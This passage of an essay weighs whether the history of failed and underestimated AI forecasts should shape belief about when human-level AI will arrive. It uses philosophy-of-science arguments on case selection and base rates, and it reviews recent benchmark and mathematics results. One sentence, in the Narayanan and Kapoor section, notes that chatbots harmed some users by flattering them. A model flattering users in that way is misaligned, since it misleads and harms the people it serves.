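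A more recent example comes from the debate over scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories succeed because they are at least partly true. The caloric theory, which said that heat is a fluid, made successful predictions although no such fluid exists. In 1999 the realist Stathis Psillos argued that its supporters had not relied on the fluid when they derived those predictions. Hasok Chang and Kyle Stanford used the historical details to show that they had. According to Schindler, philosophers now widely accept this correction. Psillos had a motive to describe the case in a way that suited realism, but other scholars could still check his description against the sources and correct it.

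Kinzel, in *Narrative and Evidence* (2015), stresses that case studies are narratives and that theory already shapes the facts in them. Schindler compares this with observation in science. Scientists describe what they observe in the terms of their theories, but their observations can still contradict those theories. Kinzel is less hopeful, because rival camps may disagree about what makes a good case study. One camp may insist on including social causes and another may leave them out. Agnes Bolinska and Joseph Martin replied in 2020 that whether social causes are needed to explain a particular episode is a question of fact. They would judge rival accounts partly by how plausible their explanations are, given everything else historians know. *Thinking through Historical Cases* agrees in principle but warns that this may be difficult.

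Thomas Nickles compared case studies to the Bible, in which anyone who looks long enough can find support for almost anything. Suppose that 60% of the episodes in a field's history would fit a doctrine if it were true, and 40% if its rival were true. Someone draws five episodes at random and all five fit. If the episodes are independent, the likelihood ratio is (0.6 / 0.4)⁵, or about 7.6, in favour of the doctrine. If a supporter instead searches a hundred episodes and presents five that fit, the ratio is about one, because they could almost certainly have found five whichever doctrine is true. The five episodes are then almost no evidence for the doctrine.

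Most selectors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If an episode that fits is b times as likely to be chosen as one that doesn't, and a proportion p of all episodes fit, then

probability that a chosen episode fits = bp / (bp + 1 − p)

With b = 2, this probability is 0.75 if the doctrine is true and about 0.57 if its rival is true. Five episodes that fit the doctrine then favour it by about 3.9 to one, so the bias removes only about half of the evidence.

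The same formula explains why cases that count against their selector's own view are valuable. An episode that doesn't fit the doctrine, drawn at random, counts 1.5 to one against it. If the episode comes from a selector who was twice as likely to choose fitting episodes, it counts about 1.7 to one against, because the selector's preference reduces the chance of presenting such an episode by a larger proportion if the doctrine is true.

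The best remedy is to use the whole record. If the supporter had reported on all hundred episodes, of which 58 fitted and 42 did not, the ratio would be 1.5¹⁶, or more than 600 to one in favour of the doctrine. Using the whole record is also the main strength of the idea Schindler defends in Lakatos, that we should prefer the theory that makes as much of the record as possible intelligible. A theory's supporters gain nothing by moving awkward episodes into external history, because each one they move lowers the theory's score. Lakatos regarded impressive external explanations as a sign of a weak theory of method.

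Kuhn doubted that the whole record exists in the form this requires. In 1980 he called Lakatos's "actual history" a myth, since historians have to interpret their data before they have any facts to count, and supporters of rival theories may not accept one another's facts. But he agreed with Lakatos that better histories often give a central role to more of the evidence. Philosophers' accounts of Ignaz Semmelweis, who discovered the cause of childbed fever, illustrate both points. Carl Hempel, Peter Lipton and Raphael Scholl each found a different method of reasoning in Semmelweis's work, but each later author had to argue that his reading explained the details better than the earlier ones did.

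It also helps if the rule for choosing cases does not come from any of the theories under test. Palmer argues that historians can identify science in many ways that don't depend on philosophers' definitions. Pitt, despite his pessimism, suggested one such way, which was to start from a group of people who had to take account of one another's work, such as Copernicus, Brahe, Kepler, Galileo and the astronomers Clavius and Scheiner. An inductivist and a follower of Popper could both accept that list, but they would still argue about how to describe what the six men did. An independent rule therefore reduces selection bias, but construction bias needs other checks.

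### A strong and a weak version

On a strong version of the objection, no record can ever decide between doctrines, because the choice of cases always determines the result. This version requires premises 3 and 4 to hold without exception. They don't, because people can choose cases by rules that rival theorists share, and theorists have chosen cases that turned out to count against them. The strong version also undermines itself, because its supporters argue from examples they chose to make a point, such as how inductivists interpreted Kepler and how Lakatos interpreted Prout. If chosen examples can never support a general claim, these examples can't support the strong version.

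The weak version of the objection survives. It requires anyone who offers a record as evidence to show that the selection of cases does not determine the result. Kuhn's criticism of the Bohr history shows why this is needed, since including matrix mechanics was enough to change the verdict. People who select cases can meet the requirement by stating their rule for including cases before looking at how they turned out, reporting the cases that count against their conclusion, and letting an opponent make a different selection to see whether the verdict changes. A record that nobody has checked this way may still have some value as evidence, but it is hard to say how much. Anyone who cites old AI forecasts, whether to dismiss present claims or to support them, must meet the same requirement.

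## The case that past failures discredit present claims

Sceptics who cite AI's record usually start with the field's founders. Between 1956 and about 1973, several founders predicted machines as capable as people by dates that have since passed. They knew as much about AI as anyone at the time and were still wrong by decades, so perhaps today's experts deserve little trust either. The strength of this argument depends partly on what the founders said, which people often misreport.

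### What the founders forecast

Muehlhauser tracked down the original wording of many early forecasts. Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, said in 1957 that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected that within a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years late. In 1960 Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do".

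The mathematician I. J. Good made four forecasts in eleven years.

| Year | What Good expected | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", which could then design better ones | In about 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | A machine that could design better machines, and then an explosion in science | 1978, at a cost of very roughly $500 million |
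| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More probably than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Between 1959 and 1970, Good's central date moved from 1979 to 1994, so it went from 20 years away to 24. The milestones in the table aren't identical, but he expected each of them to transform science.

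Marvin Minsky, another founder, was more cautious at first. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. By 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later (the figures are rounded). So 59% chose a period that ended by 2022, and nobody had built such a system by then, though the largest group had chosen the latest period offered.

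### Where the familiar story goes wrong

Muehlhauser agrees that hype about AI peaked in those years. He also found that people exaggerate some of the best-known examples.

In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980. In the same passage, he wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem-solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. This correction seems only partly right, because people can have a comparative advantage in some tasks even if machines do every task better. Simon's technical prediction was still false, but he didn't forecast that machines would take all the jobs.

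Another often-cited example is a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach, which quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled that at the time he had thought an intelligent system was somewhere between four and four hundred years away. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky expressing that view before 1981, so Minsky may have misremembered in his own favour. Either way, the *Life* quotation is too unreliable to count as a failed forecast.

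Muehlhauser concluded that the AI boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, although popular histories often describe a second round of promises about thinking machines that ended in a second disappointment. Expert systems were programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. One of them configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The collection of forecasts Muehlhauser examined contains only three about human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The phrase "AI winter" dates from 1984, when senior researchers used it to warn their own field against overpromising.

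Some early researchers were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve networks within a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in brain science. Most early papers on AI gave no dates at all. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

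With these corrections, the record contains one main period of failed forecasts about human-level AI, and not a failure in every decade.

### From past failure to present doubt

The sceptic's inference is an induction, meaning that it generalises from observed cases to new ones:

1. Experts in AI have forecast human-level AI within a few decades before.
2. Every such forecast whose date has passed was wrong, and wrong by being too early.
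3. Today's forecasters resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter.
4. So today's forecasts are probably too early as well.

Philosophers of science have debated a similar argument for decades. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists a dozen theories that once worked well but referred to things scientists no longer believe exist, such as the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, and the ether that was supposed to carry light. Laudan reckoned that for every highly successful past theory whose objects do seem to exist, one could find "half a dozen" whose objects do not.

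Many readers took this as an inductive argument that today's successful theories are probably false, because most successful theories of the past were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* objects that this conclusion is too strong, because it makes the fresh evidence for current theories irrelevant. The same objection applies to a blanket rule that AI forecasts fail, since someone who followed it would dismiss a forecast of human-level AI even on the day before it arrived, regardless of the evidence.

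Laudan used his list against a narrower claim, the scientific realists' argument that a theory's success is good evidence that it is roughly true. A sceptic about AI can similarly argue that impressive programs and expert confidence are weak evidence that a forecast date is right, because experts in the 1960s had both and their dates were badly wrong. This seems to be the best form of the sceptical argument. It implies that a forecaster needs something better than confidence to show that human-level AI is near, but it doesn't imply that human-level AI is far off.

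### Which forecasts have had time to fail

A common reply to Laudan is that he did not pick his theories at random. Moti Mizrahi collected 124 instances of the word "theory" from various sources and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of them and had abandoned 15%. This shows how much the result depends on which theories are sampled. It doesn't refute the pessimist, who predicts that scientists will later abandon many of the theories they accept now.

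The sample of AI forecasts is no better. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts by individuals and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The list's compilers worked with an organisation that had ties to the futurists, and Muehlhauser thought they might have found quite different forecasts if they had belonged to different social circles.

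Scoring forecasts of an event before it happens also introduces a bias. Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, and no forecast can be shown to be too late. In 1992, for example, anyone scoring the 1972 survey could have marked only the 27% who had said "within 20 years", and all of them were wrong. Step 2 of the sceptic's argument would therefore be true even if the forecasters as a group had been excellent.

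A fairer test includes everyone who made a forecast, whatever date they gave. The 1972 survey does this for the people it reached, and its results still support the sceptic's case. The median respondent expected human-level AI between 1992 and 2022, which was too early. This is better evidence of over-optimism than quotations from Simon, but it is only one survey, and Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question before 2005.

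### False alarms and base rates

Peter Lewis objected in 2001 that the induction from failed theories ignores base rates (how common true theories were to begin with). Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, explain the point with a medical test. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. About 51 people in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Nearly all the positive results are false, but the test is still a good one, because most of its positive results would be correct in a group where half the people were ill.

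Expert confidence about AI can be treated as a test of this kind, with human-level AI within twenty years as the "disease". Nobody had built human-level AI by 2020, so it was more than twenty years away throughout the period from 1956 to 2000. Muehlhauser places the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973 and found that few experts afterwards treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. So the test gave a false alarm in roughly 17 of those 44 years, or about 40% of the time. Suppose, generously, that experts are always confident when human-level AI really is within twenty years. Then

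probability that it is near, given confidence = p / (p + 0.4 × (1 − p))

where p is the probability that it is near before anyone asks the experts. If p is 2%, as it might reasonably have been in 1960, the answer is about 5%. If p is 50%, the answer is about 71%. The same experts with the same habits would nearly always be wrong in the first situation and usually right in the second.

The 40% is very rough, because it comes from a single episode of optimism that not everyone shared. It still shows why the correction about the 1980s matters. If experts had promised human-level AI in every decade, their confidence now would be no evidence that it is near. Because they mostly stopped after 1973, their confidence may be some evidence, though on these figures it favours that conclusion by only 2.5 to one.

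Even with this calculation, the believer still needs a value for p. Magnus and Callender present this difficulty for realists as a dilemma. If realists have independent grounds for thinking that most current theories are true, they don't need the argument from success, and without such grounds they assume what they are trying to prove. Magnus and Callender would rather argue about particular cases, such as whether atoms exist, using the evidence scientists use. For AI, that means looking at what current systems can do and how fast they are improving.

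Saatsi (2005) disputes that the pessimists made a mistake, arguing in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* that Lewis misunderstood the basic objective of their argument and that realists should go back to attacking its premises. In the AI sceptic's argument, the premise most open to attack is that today's forecasters are in much the same position as the founders.

### Whether today's forecasters are better placed

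Some realists reply to Laudan that science has changed. Gerald Doppelt argues that the best current theories have passed tests that were impossible for earlier ones, so the earlier theories' failure is weak evidence about current ones. An obvious objection is that the best theories of the past had also passed tests their predecessors could not. Doppelt replies that standards of success change more slowly than theories do, so nobody should assume that today's standards will soon look poor.

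Forecasters of AI have a similar reply. Simon and Good were mostly guessing. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that some modern forecasts rest on measured trends. These include the growth of computing power and scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as developers train it with more data and computing power. Such trends have been fairly regular, and Simon and Good had nothing comparable to work from.

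But a forecaster can get a date from a regular trend only by knowing what level of it corresponds to human ability, which the trend itself doesn't show. The three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992 also extrapolated computing power, until it reached an estimate of the brain's. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts for anyone to check how well its methods are calibrated. Today's forecasters therefore have better data than the founders had, but their methods for turning it into a date are mostly untested.

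Sarma and colleagues report that recent estimates from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates, whereas Good's shifted later. In the latest large survey of experts that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. This doesn't fit the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. But the shift alone doesn't show whether forecasters are responding to real progress or to a new wave of enthusiasm.

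### What today's sceptics infer from the record

Leading sceptics today seldom argue that present forecasts will fail simply because past ones did. In January 2026, for example, Brooks wrote that new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy move at very different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming the speeds are the same. He cites the head of a robot company who expects humanoid robots in 10% of American households by 2030. Brooks doesn't believe this, because no technology has ever spread nearly that fast. He predicts that the hands of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

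This approach has served Brooks well. In January he judged that his 2018 predictions had held up "pretty well" and had been slightly too optimistic overall, though he thinks many readers in 2018 found them very pessimistic. Some people took great offence, for instance, when he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. In mid-2026 he reported that their share in 2025 had been below 8.5%.

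His record has limits as evidence about AI. Many of his predictions say "no earlier than" a certain year, so a delay can't make them wrong. Most of them concern cars, robots and rockets, which companies have to build and maintain one at a time, while software can spread much faster. Even with rockets, he did not foresee how quickly SpaceX's Falcon 9 would add flights. Its total grew 38% a year, from 46 when he made his list to 582 by January 2026. He also expected the "next big thing" to go beyond deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, but large language models are deep learning on a huge scale.

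In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described repeated cycles of optimism and disappointment since the 1950s and blamed them partly on how little anyone understands intelligence. One fallacy she identified is treating success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. The view of chess held by AI's founders fits her diagnosis, since many of them believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. She also named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than people expected. Within two years of the paper, millions of people were talking to ChatGPT, and driverless taxis now carry passengers with some remote help. Housekeeping robots have mostly yet to arrive. Her explanation of the earlier failures may still be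 right, but it was little help in predicting which of the three would arrive first, or how soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, consider technical progress more predictable than AI's effects on society. Their example is a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, predicted what the world would look like by 2026. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Many people also expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor find that this has not materialised. Most observers did not foresee that chatbots would harm some users by flattering them.

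They think the record gives little reason to doubt forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but considerable reason to doubt forecasts of the consequences. Their evidence is a handful of examples they chose themselves. The distinction is still useful, and it counts against confident reassurance as much as confident alarm. They say AI's social effects three to five years ahead are "anyone's guess".

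### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He later became one of the best-known people warning about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 the conservative site Townhall used the forecast to argue against such warnings. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, Bolt (2026) reported that Hinton had admitted his mistake, and that AI was making workers more productive without eliminating their jobs.

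Hinton's forecast was wrong, and that is fair evidence about his forecasts of employment. To conclude that better software would end the need for new radiologists, he had to assume that reading scans is most of the job, that hospitals and regulators would let software do it alone, and that cheaper readings would not lead doctors to order more scans. If any of these assumptions was false, radiologists could keep their jobs however good the software became. The profession's survival is therefore weak evidence about whether Hinton was right about the software, and even weaker evidence about whether neural networks would keep improving.

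Hinton's failed 2016 forecast about radiologists is almost no evidence against his claim about AI risk. In 2016, someone who thought advanced AI could kill everyone and someone who thought it was harmless could have given much the same probability to hospitals still employing radiologists in 2026, so the fact that they do barely favors either view. A more careful critic could argue, with Narayanan and Kapoor, that harms as well as benefits come from deploying AI, and that the radiologists show how slow deployment can be. That argument is reasonable for harms that depend on institutions adopting AI, though it needs many more cases than one profession. It has less force against harms that don't require a hospital's or regulator's consent, such as a criminal using AI to break into computers.

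Bolt's example is also a single miss from Hinton's long career. Hinton spent decades working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, and he was right. Someone could cite that success just as easily to argue that everybody should listen to him.

### Fears that came to nothing

Some critics of AI warnings argue that because past fears unrelated to AI, such as those about coffee, overpopulation or global cooling, came to nothing, the fear of AI will too. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the coffee version the "coffeepocalypse". He replies that people have also worried too little about things that turned out to be terrible, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. One harmless example can't show which group AI belongs to. He compares the argument to saying that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish.

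Alexander looks for a stronger version of the argument. The coffee story might be meant to remind people that most alarms are false, but then somebody has to show that false alarms outnumber ignored warnings, and he doubts that anyone has. Or it might be meant as one small piece of evidence among many. Its value then depends on how the speaker found it, and a speaker who went looking for a false alarm was certain to find one. Alexander adds that the fears about coffee weren't foolish. Kings worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and the people who met in them did contribute to the French Revolution.

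He admits that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This kind of argument is much older than AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the French physiologist Charles Richet defended science against its critics in 1895 by citing two researchers who had declared in 1823 that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood. Forty years after that declaration, chemists had done it. Such stories show that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but some things that experts call impossible, such as perpetual motion, really are impossible.

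Alexander's reply works well against the comparison with coffee. It is weaker against the argument from AI's own history, because the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were forecasting much the same thing as computer scientists today, and more than half of them expected it too soon.

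## The case that recent underestimates support short timelines

Since 2022, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence reported that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes similar underestimates in a large 2022 forecasting tournament. There are exceptions, such as a 2016 survey of AI researchers that Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged "just right" in 2023.

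People who believe in short timelines, meaning early dates for human-level AI, argue that forecasters who recently underestimated AI progress a year ahead have probably also predicted human-level AI too late. Both forecasts depend on how fast the forecaster thinks AI is improving.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd gathered the fullest evidence for this view in October 2026. He compared the previous eighteen months of progress with his own forecasts and those of AI experts, company leaders, the public, and superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members, including Todd since August 2025, answer questions about AI every month.

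Several questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. One benchmark, FrontierMath, consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd forecast that the best AI system would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

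Todd also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems. He forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, but the best system scored 53% a year before that date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more on the benchmark's hard problems even by 2030.

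METR, which tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Most forecasters expected the best model to manage three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and a model did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October.

Forecasts of AI's use in business were also low, though by less. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion a year by July. Todd may have overshot, since he forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year.

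Company leaders were the main group to overestimate AI progress. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks eleven prominent predictions. By September it had marked five as settled, four of them as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei that AI would soon write 90% of code.

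### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest underestimate was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about future milestones. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these problems.

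AI solved one of them in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that an internal system proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down within a finite time, even when the motion starts out smooth. OpenAI released the proof with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that the Lean code passed several independent checks.

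More recent forecasters expected AI to solve a Millennium problem sooner than 2054, but still not this soon. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the seventeen people who answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, though that question was stricter, requiring that an AI find the proof independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish it. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Even OpenAI's staff were surprised. On 1 September they set their model to work on all six open problems, and a week later they announced the proof. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

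Some of the gap between 2054 and 2035 may come from differences in question wording. Sarma and colleagues warn that experts give substantially different dates when the same question about AI is framed differently. But the researchers' median would have been too late under any wording. Anyone who gave the event a 50% chance by the end of 2027 gains a likelihood ratio of about seven to one over Todd, and probably a higher one over most of the researchers.

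The Riemann hypothesis was also Armstrong and colleagues' example of a problem that needs insight rather than grind. Yet both proofs took an enormous amount of grind. OpenAI ran as many as 10,000 copies of its system at once for about 88 hours. Alpöge's Lean code runs to 17 million lines, and his attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages before he dismissed it as an "unreadable travesty of slop". Those pages may contain a new idea. But it seems that computing power can sometimes produce results that people thought required one. If so, Popper's argument about unpredictable discoveries has less force against forecasts of AI than it did in 2014.

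### How "AI 2027" has fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might go from clumsy assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many readers at the time thought this was extremely fast. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought progress would probably be slower than in the scenario.

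Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that AI progress was behind the pace of their *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario forecast that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than forecast. Its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion. By August 2026 the overall pace looked closer to the scenario's, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that reality was moving 70% to 90% as fast.

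In a newer assessment, one important measure is ahead of the scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times that historical rate. It had also guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. In February the same group had listed AI's contribution to research as one of the areas where reality was behind the scenario.

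This is one measure at one company, and it rests on an estimate with a wide range, so it doesn't show that the whole scenario is ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of a forecasting model by the people who reported it had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The result supports their general view that AI will accelerate AI research, but it counts against the model they had used to predict when that would happen.

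They have revised their forecasts accordingly. The milestone they followed most closely was an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. By August it was November 2027. In November the whole group forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

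The scenario did worse on politics. It had China centralising its AI companies and their computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another, as Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out*.

### Where forecasters did better

Not everyone underestimated AI progress in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that 421 people took between November 2024 and January 2025, run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The research group Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with what happened.

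| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
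| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

In AI Digest's survey, the median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and Cybench was the only benchmark where the median was far off. The respondents made their FrontierMath forecast more than half a year before Todd joined the LEAP panel, where his forecast was lower than theirs but still counted as bullish. So the underestimates Todd describes were partly due to whom the panel had recruited. AI Digest found most of its respondents through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

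Their success was also partly due to timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, and the best known score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 25%. Before the announcement, the median forecast was well below the eventual result, and afterwards it was slightly above.

The respondents' forecasts were least accurate on revenue. The companies' combined revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, but many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. This underestimate surprised Epoch AI because these respondents were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone else.

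Measures of the whole economy give much weaker support for short timelines. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he confirms that there has been none. This is compatible with AI revenue exceeding forecasts, because the American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, and even $100 billion in sales is about a third of 1% of that.

In an older tournament, the direction of forecasters' errors also depended on the kind of question. Prieto (2023) analysed 69 forecasts about AI that had come due by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but this could be due to chance. Across all the questions, Prieto found no sign of bias in either direction.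 He cautions that some of the measures had little to do with AI, and that most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT.

### From benchmarks to human-level AI

A rough calculation illustrates the believer's inference. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take more than four years to reach 97%, but they came close in about one, so progress was roughly four times as fast as he expected. The survey that Sarma and colleagues cite gives a median date of 2047 for human-level AI, which is 21 years after 2026. If the surveyed researchers underestimated the speed of progress by the same factor, the 21 years shrink to about five and the date becomes about 2031.

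The corrected date depends on which measure is used. AI Digest's median respondent expected the three companies' revenue to grow to 3.4 times the survey's baseline figure, and it grew to 6.5 times that figure. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 1.5 times the expected growth. Dividing the 21 years to 2047 by 1.5 gives 14 years, which moves the date to 2040. Forecasts of GDP and employment were about right, so a correction based on them leaves the date at 2047.

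All three calculations assume that progress will keep outrunning forecasts at the same rate. The faster trend that Todd relies on began only in 2024, and the drivers he identified were supposed to last through 2028, well short of 2047. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected progress to slow as growth in computing power and research staff slowed, unless AI took over much of the research. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to do so. FrontierMath can provide little more evidence about the trend, because a system that scores 94% has hardly any room to improve.

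The calculations also differ in what they take as a sign of human-level ability, which is the point informed people disagree on most. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away, while Lifland thinks it is much closer. According to Epoch AI, an important difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Someone with Erdil's view can keep the same timeline even if AI systems reach every benchmark score earlier than forecast.

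The mathematical proofs are better evidence against Erdil's argument than any benchmark score. Todd had suspected that AI might do well on problems with known answers and still fail to find anything new, and he was wrong. But a computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to systems that learn and search by trial and error. There is no comparable automatic check for managing a building site or a hospital ward.

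The remaining assumption is that people underestimated benchmark progress for a reason that also affects their dates for human-level AI. Some of the known reasons would affect both. Todd doubted that the speed-up of 2024 would last, and anyone who shared that doubt would tend to give late dates for human-level AI too. Other reasons apply only to benchmarks. Todd's trouble with logarithmic curves was about how test scores rise, and some of AI Digest's respondents guessed low on Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

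Forecasters may also have been overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% confident in, and on one question the ranges were so narrow that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them. If overconfidence fully explained the misses, they would be a reason to widen the range of dates for human-level AI in both directions, but not to expect it sooner. Overconfidence fits the revenue forecasts in AI Digest's survey, where each range was meant to have an 80% chance of containing the answer and only 58% did. It fits the benchmark forecasts less well, since on three of the five benchmarks about 86% of the ranges contained the answer.

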